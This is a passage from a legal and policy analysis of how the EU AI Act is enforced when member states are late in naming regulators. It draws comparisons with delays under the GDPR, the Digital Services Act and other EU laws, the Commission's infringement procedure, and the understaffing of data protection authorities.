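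Collective actions can overcome some of these obstacles for consumers. Article 110 of the AI Act brings the Act under the EU's directive on representative actions, so approved consumer organisations can ask a court to stop an infringement that harms consumers and, in some cases, to order compensation. This could help people who deal with a chatbot that does not identify itself as a machine. Employees are not consumers in their dealings with an employer, so the employee would need a trade union or a works council, and whether either can sue depends on national law.

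### Can another regulator act?

A data protection authority is the most likely substitute. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and the software processes personal data because it analyses the faces of identifiable people and scores them. The employer needs a lawful basis for this, and consent rarely works in employment because staff can't easily refuse. The employer could claim a legitimate interest in knowing how meetings go, but it would struggle to defend that claim when the means are illegal. The authority can order the employer to stop and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, a serious threat even though the AI Act's maximum for a prohibited practice is higher.

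In 2022, before the AI Act, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (roughly €700,000) for using software that assessed customers' emotions in recorded phone calls. The case is a precedent for penalizing the use of such software without an AI law.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did the most to show how far the GDPR reaches when there is no AI supervisor. On 30 January 2025, three days before the AI Act's bans began to apply, it ordered the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The companies had told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for processing data without a valid legal basis, providing an inadequate privacy notice and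 having no working age check. Both decisions came before Italy had named its AI authorities.

These cases also show the limits of relying on a data protection authority. The Garante enforced rules about personal data and did not decide whether either chatbot complied with the AI Act. Many AI duties, such as putting a machine-readable mark on generated content, have little to do with personal data. The Garante could also act alone partly because neither company had its main establishment in another EU country. If one had, the GDPR would normally have given the lead to that country's authority. This second limit does not apply to an employer that operates only in the authority's own country.

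A regulator may sometimes take account of a law that it does not enforce. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that the authority could consider a breach of the GDPR when deciding whether Meta had abused its market power. The authority had to cooperate with the data protection authorities and could not contradict their decisions. By the same logic, a data protection authority or labour inspectorate could treat the breach of Article 5 of the AI Act as one reason why the employer's monitoring is unlawful under the rules it does enforce. The duty to cooperate would be hard to fulfil, though, since there is no AI authority to consult.

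The law firm CMS argues that existing regulators are already AI supervisors. If it is right, the country needs no substitute. CMS relies mostly on Article 74 of the Act, which points to financial supervisors for financial institutions, and to data protection or similar authorities for some uses in policing, migration and justice. It reasons that AI is too much a part of ordinary products and services for a single authority to supervise all of it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) is more cautious, saying that a separate authority "may be in charge" of checks in such areas.

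The argument is fairly strong for a bank's credit-scoring system, because the Act identifies the supervisor. It hardly applies to the employer in the example. Even if that employer were a bank, the rule for financial institutions covers only high-risk systems directly connected with financial services, and scoring one's own staff is not a financial service. For police and migration uses, Article 74 requires states to designate the authority, so the same gap arises where a state has not done so.

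A fine from a substitute authority may also reduce a later one. Article 99 requires an authority to consider, where appropriate, any fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same activity, including fines under other laws. The Charter also restricts punishing the same conduct twice. If the data protection authority fines the employer in 2026, an AI authority that starts work in 2027 may have less scope to fine it for the same conduct.

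### Is the state liable?

EU law can require a state to compensate people for harm caused by its failure to act. The Court of Justice established this principle in *Andrea Francovich and Danila Bonifaci and others v Italian Republic* (1991), a case that resembles an enforcement vacuum unusually closely. Francovich had worked for an electronics firm in Vicenza that paid him only occasionally. A court ordered the firm to pay him about 6 million lire, but the bailiff could not recover the money. Bonifaci and 33 colleagues had lost more than 253 million lire in wages when their employer became insolvent.

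An EU directive required every state to set up a guarantee institution by October 1983 to cover wages owed by insolvent employers, but Italy had not done so. The Court of Justice found that the directive was precise enough about who was entitled to money and the minimum they should get. But it did not identify who had to pay, because it left states to organise and finance the institutions. Workers therefore could not enforce their right under the directive in court.

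The Court held that Italy had to compensate them instead, because a right would be worth little if a state could defeat it by doing nothing. It set three conditions for compensation when a state fails to carry out a directive. The directive must be meant to give rights to individuals, its text must make the content of those rights clear, and the state's breach must have caused the loss. In later cases the Court also required the breach to be sufficiently serious. A complete failure to act by the deadline normally meets that requirement.

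A state that is more than a year late in naming an AI authority would probably meet the test of seriousness. The employee would have more difficulty showing that the duty to name an authority gives her a right. The ban protects her, but it was her employer who broke it, while the state broke Articles 70 and 99, which concern how supervision is organised.

The Court of Justice case *Paul and Others* (2004) arose after a German bank failed in 1997 and three of its customers lost deposits of between about 67,000 and 131,000 marks. The bank belonged to no deposit-guarantee scheme, and Germany was three years late in implementing the directive that required one. A court in Bonn awarded each customer the equivalent of €20,000, the minimum that the directive guaranteed. The customers also sought the rest of their money, arguing that the supervisor should have acted against the bank earlier.

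The depositors lost because the Court of Justice accepted a German rule that the supervisor worked only in the public interest. The banking directives imposed supervisory duties on the authorities and mentioned depositor protection among their aims, but the Court considered this insufficient to give depositors a right to good supervision. It noted that banking supervision is complex and has to protect many interests. A government without an AI authority could make the same argument about supervising AI.

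The employee has two replies. First, Article 85 gives every person the right to complain to an authority, and that right is useless unless the state creates the authority. The bank's depositors had no such provision. Second, the Court gave weight to the depositors' guaranteed minimum compensation, whereas the AI Act has no compensation fund. These replies make her case stronger than the depositors', but probably not strong enough to win, because Article 85 only obliges the authority to take a complaint into account.

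She would then have to prove causation, which is harder still. She must show that a properly designated authority would have received her complaint, investigated the employer and stopped the software before it harmed her, and few authorities work that fast. The government could also argue that she was free to sue the employer directly, so stronger rights under *Muñoz* would weaken her claim against the state.

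If she lost the job because of a low score, she can at least calculate her loss. For most of her colleagues, the only harm is the intrusion itself, and a court may award too little for that to justify suing a government.

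## How governments are made to appoint regulators

People harmed by the lack of a regulator have little chance of winning damages from the state, so most of the pressure on governments that are late to appoint one comes from the European Commission. Under the infringement procedure, the Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law. Many governments comply after the Commission's first letter. But the later steps are slow, and a government that names no AI authority can lose in court without paying a fine.

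### From a first letter to a fine

The Commission starts with a letter of formal notice, which sets out the suspected breach and normally gives the government two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can send a reasoned opinion, a formal finding that the state has broken EU law, usually with another two months to comply. After that it can refer the case to the Court. The Commission has no deadline for moving from one step to the next, and a citizen cannot force it to bring a case.

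Years can pass between the steps of an infringement case. According to the European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026), a summary of its main decisions of 8 July 2026, the Commission sent Germany a letter in April 2022 about gaps in its data protection rules for law enforcement and issued the reasoned opinion more than four years later.

A government can also set the procedure back by changing its law partway through. The Commission sent Slovenia a first letter about the European arrest warrant in February 2022 and a reasoned opinion in May 2025. Slovenia then amended its law, but the Commission found new faults in the amendment and returned the case to the letter stage in July 2026. The same could happen in an AI case if a state that had no regulator responded by appointing one without powers.

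The Court's first judgment only declares that the state has broken the law. If the state still does not comply, a second case may end in a financial penalty, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial activities*. Article 260(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union governs this second case, which begins with another letter from the Commission. Belgium has reached this stage over public bodies that pay their suppliers late. The Commission's file dates from 2019, and the Court ruled against Belgium in June 2025. The Commission sent the next letter in July 2026 because the Walloon Region was still paying late, but it had not yet asked for a financial penalty.

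The one shortcut is Article 260(3), which lets the Commission request a fine in the first case if a state has failed to notify the national laws that transpose a directive. The Court may then impose a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both, up to the amount the Commission requested. The shortcut does not cover regulations, even those that, like the AI Act, require states to name an authority and set penalties. It also does not apply when a state has notified its law but ignores it in practice.

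The Commission's court referrals follow this distinction between directives and regulations. In July 2026 it took Spain to court over a banking directive that Spain had not transposed, and asked for financial sanctions. It also sued Spain for leaving its platform regulator without powers under the Digital Services Act, a breach Spain does not dispute. The Act is a regulation, and the Commission asked only for a declaration and costs, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-841/25* (2026).

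So the treaty is more lenient where delay arguably does more harm, since a regulation binds companies even while nobody can enforce it. If a state continues a breach after a declaratory judgment, however, it will struggle to argue that the breach is not serious, so the judgment still removes one obstacle to a claim for damages.

### Five laws compared

The table shows months from each law's deadline, with the number of states in brackets. Four of the deadlines were for naming authorities, while the deadline for NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in critical sectors, was for adopting national laws.

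| Law | Deadline | First letters | Reasoned opinions | Decision to refer | Fine possible in first case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Governance Act | 24 September 2023 | 8 months (18) | 15 months (10) | None known | No |
| Digital Services Act, dates for Spain | 17 February 2024 | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months (5, including Spain) | No |
| Deforestation Regulation | 30 December 2023 | 35 months (4) | None yet | None yet | No |
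| NIS2 directive | 17 October 2024 | 1 month (23) | 7 months (19) | 21 months (4) | Yes |
| AI Act | 2 August 2025 | None known after 16 months | None known | None known | No |

The Commission sent the NIS2 letters only six weeks after the deadline. This speed is normal for directives, because governments must notify the Commission of their national laws and it can quickly see which notifications are missing. In March 2026 it wrote to several governments about a directive due that January (Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission opens infringement procedures against Member States*, 2026). It also sent letters about a directive on electronic evidence that had been due only on 18 February (the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*).

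The Commission enforces regulations more slowly. The closest parallel to the AI Act's penalty rules is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a regulation on the IT security of banks and insurers. It required states to notify their penalty rules by 17 January 2025, and the Commission sent its letters to Spain, France and Latvia almost 18 months later. In the same July 2026 package, it opened a case against Bulgaria for failures under a 2019 regulation on the ingredients of homemade explosives, including not naming an authority.

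The prospect of a fine did not speed up the later stages of the NIS2 case. The Commission waited 14 months after the reasoned opinions before referring Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the Court, so the Digital Services Act cases were referred sooner after their deadline. Cases also do not reach the judges as soon as the Commission decides to refer them. It announced the referral of Spain under the Digital Services Act on 7 May 2025 but did not file the action until 17 December.

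The Data Governance Act regulates companies and public bodies that help others share data. The European Commission sent letters about it to 18 states, including Germany, France and Italy, according to Stieffatre, in *European Commission reminds 18 Member States*. It opened a separate case against Ireland two months later, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CCPC ‘set for new data-sharing role’* (2024). The Data Act, a related regulation, seems to be going no better. Eleven months after it began to apply, only six of 21 states surveyed had named their authorities, according to Cullen International's *Competent authorities for EU data rules* (2026).

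The longest wait, 35 months, was under the Deforestation Regulation, which aims to keep goods linked to forest loss off the EU market. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that Greece, Malta and Poland had either named no authorities or not told the Commission about them, while Bulgaria had named authorities for every commodity except rubber. The EU had postponed the regulation's duties on companies, so the missing authorities did less damage than one would expect from so long a wait.

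### No known case under the AI Act

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened a case over missing AI authorities, although only about eleven of the 27 member states are known to have named both kinds. The July package lists no such case. It covers only the main decisions, so it could omit a single letter, but it would probably have included letters about the AI Act to a dozen or more governments.

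The most likely reason is that the Commission was rewriting the law. The AI Omnibus was going through the EU institutions from November 2025 to July 2026, and suing governments over a timetable that the Commission wanted to relax would have been awkward. The deforestation letters also came only after postponements. The Data Governance Act fits this explanation less well. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal it and move parts of it into the Data Act, but it had issued the reasoned opinions eleven months earlier.

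A second possible reason is that national authorities had few powers under the AI Act before August 2026. Neither reason still holds, because the Omnibus is law and the transparency duties and the bans now need supervisors.

The Commission took almost 17 months to go from its letter to Spain under the Digital Services Act to a court filing. If it sent its first letters about missing AI authorities in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, a case would reach the Court around June 2028, six months after the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III begin to apply. The Court would probably need at least another year. A Hungarian case about a mining fee, registered in 2024, ended in January 2026, and the Commission sent its post-judgment letter almost six months later. At that pace, no state is likely to pay a fine for a missing AI authority before 2030.

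### Poland's missing platform regulator

The Digital Services Act requires each country to have a digital services coordinator, which takes users' complaints about online platforms and supervises the platforms based there. Poland had none when the deadline passed in February 2024. The Commission referred Poland to the Court in May 2025, along with Czechia, Cyprus, Portugal and Spain, which had named coordinators but not given them the necessary powers, according to Kroet, in *European Commission sues five countries for not applying digital platform rules*.

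Six days after the referral, the Polish government adopted a resolution making the head of the telecoms regulator, UKE, temporary coordinator. The resolution restricted the job to a short list of tasks, as UKE's *Digital Services Coordinator* page explains. According to a Polish NGO letter of 5 January 2026, published by ngo.pl (2026), users still had nobody to complain to if a platform deleted a post without giving reasons, showed children targeted advertising or made it much easier to accept tracking than to refuse it.

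Without a Polish regulator, no one could open proceedings against platforms based in Poland, such as the marketplace Allegro and the link-sharing site Wykop. The Act gives the home country exclusive power to enforce most of a platform's duties, unless the platform is very large and the Commission also supervises it. Users of Polish platforms in other EU countries therefore had no regulator overseeing those platforms either.

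The NGO letter also complains that Poland had no independent bodies to settle disputes between users and platforms out of court. A coordinator has to certify these bodies, so none could get approval in Poland. Polish users could turn to bodies certified in other countries, if those bodies handled cases in a suitable language. To get non-public data from the largest platforms, researchers need approval from the coordinator in the platform's home country, often Ireland. They can apply there directly, but Polish researchers had no coordinator at home to make an initial assessment of their application.

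The gap mattered less for the biggest platforms because the Commission supervises them itself. In late December 2025, a secretary of state at the digital ministry asked the Commission to act against the large-scale spread on TikTok of AI-generated content urging Poland to leave the EU (Standerski, 2025, *Request to initiate proceedings concerning the TikTok platform*). Only the Commission can enforce the special duties of very large platforms, so he would probably have had to write to it anyway, but a working coordinator could have collected users' complaints as evidence.

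Poland's parliament passed a law to fill the gap, but President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it in January 2026. Polskie Radio (2026) reported that the Commission responded by urging Poland to adopt the rules and pointing to the court referral. The referral was already eight months old and evidently had not changed the president's mind. Even a fine would have affected the government's budget more than the president.

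The government then split the bill in two, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes law on removing harmful online content* (2026). Nawrocki signed the part that made the head of UKE the permanent coordinator. On 6 November 2026, almost 33 months after the deadline, users could start complaining to UKE about Facebook, TikTok, X and other services (WirtualneMedia.pl's *Można już składać skargi na Facebooka, Instagrama, TikToka i X* (2026)). Ewelina Żak, who heads the responsible department, said in Rzeczpospolita's *Platformy społecznościowe już nie będą bezkarne. Nowe prawo wchodzi w życie* (2026) that a complaint does not automatically restore a deleted post or a blocked account. A complaint lets UKE examine whether the platform is following the rules.

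A week later Nawrocki vetoed the second part, which would have let UKE and the broadcasting regulator order certain content blocked, including threats based on race or religion. He argued that the powers went too far and could serve as "censorship". Government figures replied that the veto would leave young people in particular more exposed to dangerous content. The veto left Poland with the only coordinator in the EU that cannot block illegal content, according to Gazeta.pl's *Polska jedynym krajem w UE, w którym koordynator DSA nie ma uprawnień*.

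### What the first letters achieve

Poland is an extreme case, so its experience gives only limited support to the view that the infringement procedure is too slow to matter. Most states that get a letter never end up in court. Of the 18 states that received letters about the Data Governance Act in May 2024, only ten received a reasoned opinion that December. In January 2026 the Commission wrote to 20 states about a directive on intelligent transport systems, and by July half of them had notified their laws. Over the same months, the number of states that had not notified their laws under a directive on asbestos fell from ten to six.

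The Digital Services Act letters of July 2024 had a similar effect. They went to Belgium, Croatia, Spain, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission orders six Member States to designate national DSA coordinator*. In December the Commission took a further step against Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain (Radel-Cormann (2025), *Follow up on infringement proceedings against EU member states*). Of the six, only Spain was among the five states referred to the Court in May 2025.

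These numbers probably make the letters look more effective than they are, because a state can leave the Commission's list without fully complying. Slovakia received a letter about the Data Governance Act and was not among the ten states that got a reasoned opinion, but Cullen International found that in August 2026 it still had not designated all its authorities. Some governments also respond by naming an authority without giving it powers. The European Commission's *Commission calls on 10 Member States to comply* (2024) notes that some of the ten had named authorities but none had fully empowered them.

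Many governments would also have acted without a letter, because their bills were already in parliament. Germany and Poland passed their AI laws in 2026 with no known case against them. There is no good way to separate the effect of a letter from the normal pace of legislation. However, the number of late states fell from 20 to ten in under six months, which is fast enough to suggest that the letters help.

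The threat of an early fine seems to make less difference than expected. Ten months after the NIS2 deadline, eight states still had no law, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025), and four of them delayed long enough to be referred to the Court. Under the Digital Services Act, which carried no such threat, the Commission was pursuing six states after 15 months. It had referred five to the Court and had just sent Bulgaria a reasoned opinion. The comparison is rough, since passing a cybersecurity law for 18 sectors takes more work than appointing a coordinator, but it suggests that many governments respond to the legal complaint itself, or to the embarrassment, well before money is at stake. If so, the lack of letters under the AI Act matters more than the lack of fines.

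The procedure works fastest when a government only has to undo something. In December 2025 the Slovak parliament voted to dissolve the country's Whistleblower Protection Office. The Commission opened a case in January, and Slovakia repealed the change before it took effect. Slovakia also ended discriminatory diesel prices for foreign drivers within about a week of a letter from the Commission. Setting up a regulator takes a law, a budget and recruitment, so even a willing government cannot do it within the letter's two-month deadline.

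Understaffing is the hardest problem to tackle this way. The Commission can easily show that a government has named no authority or adopted no penalty rules, but whether staffing is "adequate" is a matter of judgement. Agence Europe's report on the July 2024 letters mentions missing resources as well as missing coordinators, but by the time the case against Spain reached the Court, it concerned only legal powers and penalty rules. A government that passes the required law but underfunds the authority probably has little to fear from the procedure.

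Domestic politics can also matter more than Commission pressure. Poland's AI and platform regulators both became ready to take complaints in early November 2026. The AI regulator was 15 months late, with no known infringement case against Poland over the delay. The platform regulator was almost 33 months late, even though the Commission had referred Poland to the Court. The same president had to sign both laws, but only the platform bill included powers to block online content, which he regarded as censorship.

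## What happened when data protection authorities were late or understaffed

The EU had a similar problem with the GDPR, which applied in every member state from 25 May 2018 and also relied on national laws to complete it. Most countries already had a data protection authority, which should have made the change easier. But Slovenia's authority could not impose a GDPR fine until 2023, and many authorities that had full powers from the start have never had enough staff to use them properly.

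### Slovenia: old fines for a new law

Slovenia published a first draft of its national data protection law in 2017, before the GDPR applied. According to Frantar and Gajšek, lawyers at Schönherr, parliament adopted the final version on 15 December 2022. The law took effect on 26 January 2023, four years and eight months after the GDPR began to bind Slovenian companies.

During that time the country's authority, the Information Commissioner, could take complaints, inspect companies and issue some orders. It could fine only under the few parts of the Data Protection Act of 2004 that the GDPR had not displaced, including the rules on video surveillance and biometric data. Those fines started at €4,170, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss, whereas GDPR fines can run into millions.

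Lower courts initially ruled that the authority could not impose the old fines for breaches of the surviving provisions either. A higher court and the Supreme Court ruled in the authority's favour in 2021, according to that year's annual report by the authority, Informacijski pooblaščenec. Frantar and Gajšek read these rulings as also allowing the old fines for breaches of the GDPR itself. The authority evidently did not, since it wrote in the same report that it still could not penalise GDPR breaches.

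The authority later gave yearly figures in its reply to a questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities coordinate, published the reply as its *Report on the application of the GDPR under Article 97* (2023). All the fines in the table come from the 2004 act.

| Year | Complaints received | National complaints closed | Own-initiative investigations | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
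| 2018 | 648 | 751 | 90 | 20 |
| 2019 | 1,136 | 1,050 | 37 | 44 |
| 2020 | 1,208 | 1,206 | 151 | 58 |
| 2021 | 1,299 | 1,202 | 48 | 18 |
| 2022 | 1,188 | 1,279 | 31 | 75 |

The drop in fines in 2021 and the jump in 2022 probably reflect the dispute in the courts. The authority used the powers it had to deal with complaints as they came in, rather than holding them until it could impose fines. It received 5,479 complaints over the five years and closed 5,488. Over the same period it issued 403 warnings and 134 reprimands under national law, and 84 orders or other corrective measures.

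The authority said it issued few orders because most companies fixed the problem while the case was still open. This suggests that an authority can achieve quite a lot without large fines once it has contacted a company. But it is weak evidence about the companies the authority never contacted, which had less reason to worry about the GDPR than their competitors in other countries.

Much of the remaining work was advice. The authority, which had about 30 staff working on data protection, advised 3,647 people and organisations in 2021, mostly by telephone. It also ran preventive checks on web hosts, nurseries, schools and taxi firms. Many of the taxi firms were keeping records of customers' past journeys without properly telling them or getting their consent.

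Without the law, companies also could not get GDPR certification, and the Slovenian authority, Informacijski pooblaščenec, found it much harder to take part in cross-border investigations. A provider of high-risk AI may be similarly stuck without a notifying authority. In an earlier annual report, Informacijski pooblaščenec attributed many of the breaches it found to ignorance of the rules, and the ignorance partly to the missing law. The authority had an interest in saying this because it was waiting for the law, but the claim is plausible, since the law was supposed to clarify how parts of the GDPR worked in Slovenia.

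The European Commission was slow to react. According to Digital Watch's *Commission urges Slovenia to fulfil its obligations under the GDPR*, it sent its letter of formal notice on 9 February 2022, more than 44 months after the GDPR began to apply. This was a longer wait than the 35 months under the Deforestation Regulation. In July the European Commission (2022) announced a reasoned opinion, and Slovenia's parliament passed the law five months later. Horvat Kous, in *Slovenia finally adopts a new Data Protection Act*, thinks the pressure may have had some influence, but notes that Slovenia also elected a new parliament in 2022, which passed many laws within a few months.

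### After the Slovenian law arrived

The new law did not apply to earlier GDPR breaches. The authority opened its first penalty proceedings under the GDPR in 2023, but only for breaches committed after 26 January of that year, according to Informacijski pooblaščenec's annual report, *Letno poročilo 2023*. A company that broke the GDPR in 2019 and stopped in 2022 therefore escaped a fine, unless it had also broken one of the surviving rules in the old act. Slovenia is only one country, but a new AI authority would probably be just as cautious about fining past breaches.

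In late October 2023, nine months after the law took effect, the authority, Informacijski pooblaščenec, had not finished any cases about GDPR breaches under the new rules. In its annual report, it described some of the procedural provisions as unclear. It wrote in a later report that it would need to draw on the practice of authorities in other countries that had been applying the GDPR for years. Slovenia's delay therefore lasted longer than the gap between the two laws, because its authority was only starting to learn how to run such cases.

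In October 2024 the authority fined the owner of the Dodo Pizza franchise in Slovenia €25,000 for unlawfully monitoring employees, as DataGuidance's *Slovenia* reports. The largest fine so far, €71,474, went to an employer in December 2025. According to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Slovenia* (2026), the employer had secretly installed software on some employees' computers that recorded their screens for months and, in some cases, also recorded sound.

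However, the number of fines has stayed below its 2022 level. CMS counts 75 in 2022, under the old act, then 38 in 2023, 47 in 2024 and 51 in 2025. The new law mainly changed what the authority could punish and how severely, but the penalties have still been modest. An offender who does not go to court can pay half the fine within eight days of the decision becoming final. This further weakens the penalty, but it probably saves a small authority much litigation.

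### Belgium: an authority without its leaders

Before the GDPR applied, Belgium's parliament passed a law that turned the old Privacy Commission into a Data Protection Authority with the power to impose GDPR fines. But the law divided the authority into six bodies, and nobody had appointed their leaders.

LexGO's *Reform of Belgian Data Protection Authority still not put into practice* reports that eight months later the executive committee was still empty because no candidate knew enough German, one of Belgium's three official languages. The authority therefore could not start investigating companies proactively, according to the article. Parliament appointed the committee on 28 March 2019 (LexGO's *Members Belgian Data Protection Authority (finally) appointed*). Its members took their oath on 25 April, eleven months after the GDPR began to apply (the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, 2019).

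The authority was working in the meantime. An early review of its own work, summarised by Mondaq, counted 3,599 requests for information, 148 complaints and 137 advisory files since May 2018. It had also launched its first investigations. But the chamber that was to decide disputes had no appointed members. Checking only whether Belgium had a law and a named authority would not have revealed this activity or the vacancies.

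Belgium's gap was much shorter than Slovenia's, probably because filling a post takes a vote, while passing a law takes the whole legislative process, which can start again after an election.

### Full powers, too few people

Slovenia was the last member state to pass a law supplementing the GDPR, so from 2023 no authority was still waiting for one. But most authorities said they could not do their job with the staff they had.

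The best account of this is *GDPR in practice* (2024), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). It draws on 70 interviews that FRA conducted between June 2022 and June 2023 at data protection authorities in all 27 member states. At most of them, FRA separately interviewed the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and an official who dealt with complaints, investigations or sanctions.

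The Commission's first review of the GDPR found that staff had grown by 42% and budgets by 49% across the authorities as a group. But the workload had grown too, and interviewees in only six countries considered their authority's staffing sufficient. EDPB data from 2023, which FRA also cites, show 20 authorities short of money and 23 short of staff. A staff member at one authority said that complaints had risen by 80% in two years and would probably pass 20,000 that year.

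The regulators were describing their own budgets, and FRA did not check their claims. At two authorities, managers considered the resources sufficient, while legal officers said they could not open certain investigations. Still, outside reviews support the general complaint that authorities lack resources. Lithuania's justice ministry audited the country's data protection authority in 2021 and found that the authority needed to double its staff. Three studies for the Dutch justice ministry confirmed that the Dutch authority had financial problems.

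Slovenia's authority was still short of staff once it had its law. Its 2023 plan provided for 51 employees, but it had money for only 48, and about a third of those worked on access to public documents instead of data protection. By 2026 its budget had grown by more than a third, to about €3.6 million, but CMS reports a staff of 45.

The EDPB itself had a budget of €8.8 million and 47 staff in 2025, according to its annual report, *Clarity in action* (2026). The staff helped to draft 29 opinions and organised more than 500 meetings that year. Isabelle Vereecken, who has run the secretariat since 2018, said that her first requests for staff had been too cautious and that staffing no longer matched the workload. She would now advise her earlier self to "start bigger". The secretariat got more staff for 2026.

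### How a shortage changes what an authority does

The GDPR obliges data protection authorities to handle every complaint, including trivial ones, but they are under no comparable pressure to open investigations on their own initiative. Understaffed authorities therefore drop these investigations when time is short. Interviewees told FRA that they had also cut back on awareness campaigns and on advice to lawmakers and companies.

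From the first year of the GDPR, complaints far outnumbered the investigations that authorities started themselves. Austria's authority investigated each of more than 1,600 complaints that year and opened 143 investigations on its own initiative, according to *GDPR at One*, a paper by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In Slovenia, own-initiative investigations fell from 151 in 2020 to 31 in 2022, while complaints stayed at around 1,200 a year. The 2020 peak shows that many complaints do not always mean few own-initiative investigations, but in 2022 the authority received 38 complaints for every investigation it started itself.

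Complaints are a biased sample of what goes wrong, because people complain about what they can see. Unlawful video surveillance and direct marketing are among the most common subjects of complaints in Slovenia, and many of the 2023 reports were about cameras that private individuals had put up on their own property. Neighbours can easily see a camera, but a rejected job applicant usually has no way of knowing that software scored her application, let alone that it scored her badly for an unlawful reason. An authority that depends on complaints will tend to miss such systems.

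Authorities do sometimes find out about software that employers install secretly, as they did with the Slovenian employer that received the largest fine. But someone has to discover such software before anyone can report it, and in this case it had been running for months.

Some authorities have found ways to save time. Denmark's authority took between two and four years to handle a case in 2015. By reorganising its procedures, it cut this to less than one year in 2022, which left more time for preventive work. Spain's authority uses an online form and automated sorting to separate serious complaints from minor ones. So part of the problem is organisation rather than money, although FRA collected these examples from interviews and did not test whether they worked.

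AI may undo some of the savings. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024. He linked the rise to the growing use of automated and AI-based tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Most of the complaints were inadmissible, but staff still had to read them.

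Staff turnover makes the shortage worse. Interviewees at eight or more authorities told FRA that IT specialists left for better-paid private jobs once the authority had trained them. One authority had only two IT experts. At another, only two people in the complaints and investigations unit had stayed for more than six years, and some new colleagues left within a year. Authorities that recruit through general civil service competitions often get generalists, who need training and may move to another ministry soon afterwards.

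An authority in this position can still process routine complaints, but it will struggle with a case that takes three years and depends on one person who understands the technology. Some of the staff who leave go to work for companies the authority supervises, and one interviewee said it was hard to find a data protection specialist with no conflict of interest.

Large companies have lawyers who can contest every step of such a case. Several interviewees said that people and companies were challenging authorities' decisions in court more often, and that defending those decisions took a lot of money and staff time. The EDPB was a party in 15 cases before the EU courts in 2025. Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp had brought nine of them, including one dating from 2022, Ireland's data protection authority had brought three, and TikTok had brought one. The EDPB used outside lawyers in all 15 cases,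 which a small national authority may not be able to afford.

It is harder to show that companies win by outlasting regulators. The Slovenian authority reported that companies and others had challenged 41 of its decisions finding a GDPR infringement and had won eight times, mainly for procedural reasons. The authority usually won, but procedural mistakes are what one would expect from an overworked legal team. The figures also leave out any cases that an authority never opens because it fears the cost.

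Shortages may also affect who gets investigated. In most countries the authority submits its budget to a ministry for approval, and ministries run some of the largest databases of personal data. A few interviewees worried that if an authority did not investigate the ministry that controlled its budget, it would look compromised even if it wasn't. Two authorities had limited their investigations to the capital city because of travel costs.

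### What carries over to AI supervisors

The staffing problem will probably be worse for AI. FRA found that newer authorities and those in smaller countries were generally the worst off, and AI supervisors are new to the job almost everywhere. Slovenia's authority took most of a year to start its first GDPR cases, even with years of experience under the 2004 act. Poland's new AI commission had to start with a chairperson and a website. It also needs people who understand machine learning, and the employers competing for them pay far more than those hiring privacy lawyers did in 2018.

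Giving the work to an existing body avoids some of these problems, since it already has offices, a payroll and a legal department. But several of the bodies governments have chosen are data protection authorities that told FRA they were understaffed. Some interviewees already expected the AI Act to give them new tasks, and complained that earlier EU laws had done so without more money. An authority that must answer privacy complaints by law but can choose whether to inspect an AI system will probably answer the complaints first.

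The AI Act requires less of authorities in handling complaints than the GDPR does, so an AI authority can in principle spend more time investigating systems that harm people who are unaware of them. But an individual employee or job applicant also has less control over whether the authority looks at her case. It is unclear whether authorities will use this freedom well, because a small office may end up handling fewer complaints and also investigating fewer of these systems.

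The Slovenian case also suggests that the AI enforcement gap is deeper in one respect. Slovenia's older privacy law still applied in part, so the authority could keep fining companies for unlawful cameras while it waited. There was no earlier AI act, and data protection law covers only part of the same conduct. For the rest, a country that has not named an AI authority cannot issue even the warnings that Slovenia relied on.

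Late AI authorities, however, have had some time to prepare that data protection authorities did not, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Vereecken's advice about starting bigger is most useful to them now, while governments are still setting the first budgets. Once an authority has managed for a few years with ten people, the finance ministry may well conclude that ten is enough. FRA heard that budget authorities in four countries had refused data protection regulators more money on the grounds that the regulators' functions had not changed.

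## Whether companies choose the country with the weakest supervisor

A country with no AI supervisor, or a very small one, might attract companies that want to avoid inspection. Forum shopping is when a company chooses where to establish itself or seek approval because that country's supervisor seems likely to be more lenient. Campaigners have long suspected large technology companies of doing this in Ireland. The motive is hard to prove because companies don't publish it and usually have several reasons to choose the same country.

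Proving that a company chose a country for its weak supervisor requires showing that it moved after the EU made the rule in question, that the new country's authority was more lenient than the alternatives, and that tax, language and the supply of skilled staff do not explain the move just as well. Timing is the easiest of these to check, and it rules out some of the best-known suspected cases.

### How the one-stop shop works

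The GDPR gives companies a strong reason to care where in the EU they set up, because its one-stop shop puts one national authority in charge of a company's cross-border cases. This lead authority is in the country where the company has its main establishment. That is normally its EU head office, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data.

Suppose an Austrian complains to the Austrian authority about a social network with its European head office in Dublin. The Austrian authority passes the complaint to the Irish one, which investigates and writes a draft decision. The Irish authority sends the draft to the authorities of the other countries whose residents the case affects, and they have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute by a binding vote, and the Irish authority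 issues a final decision that follows the EDPB's ruling.

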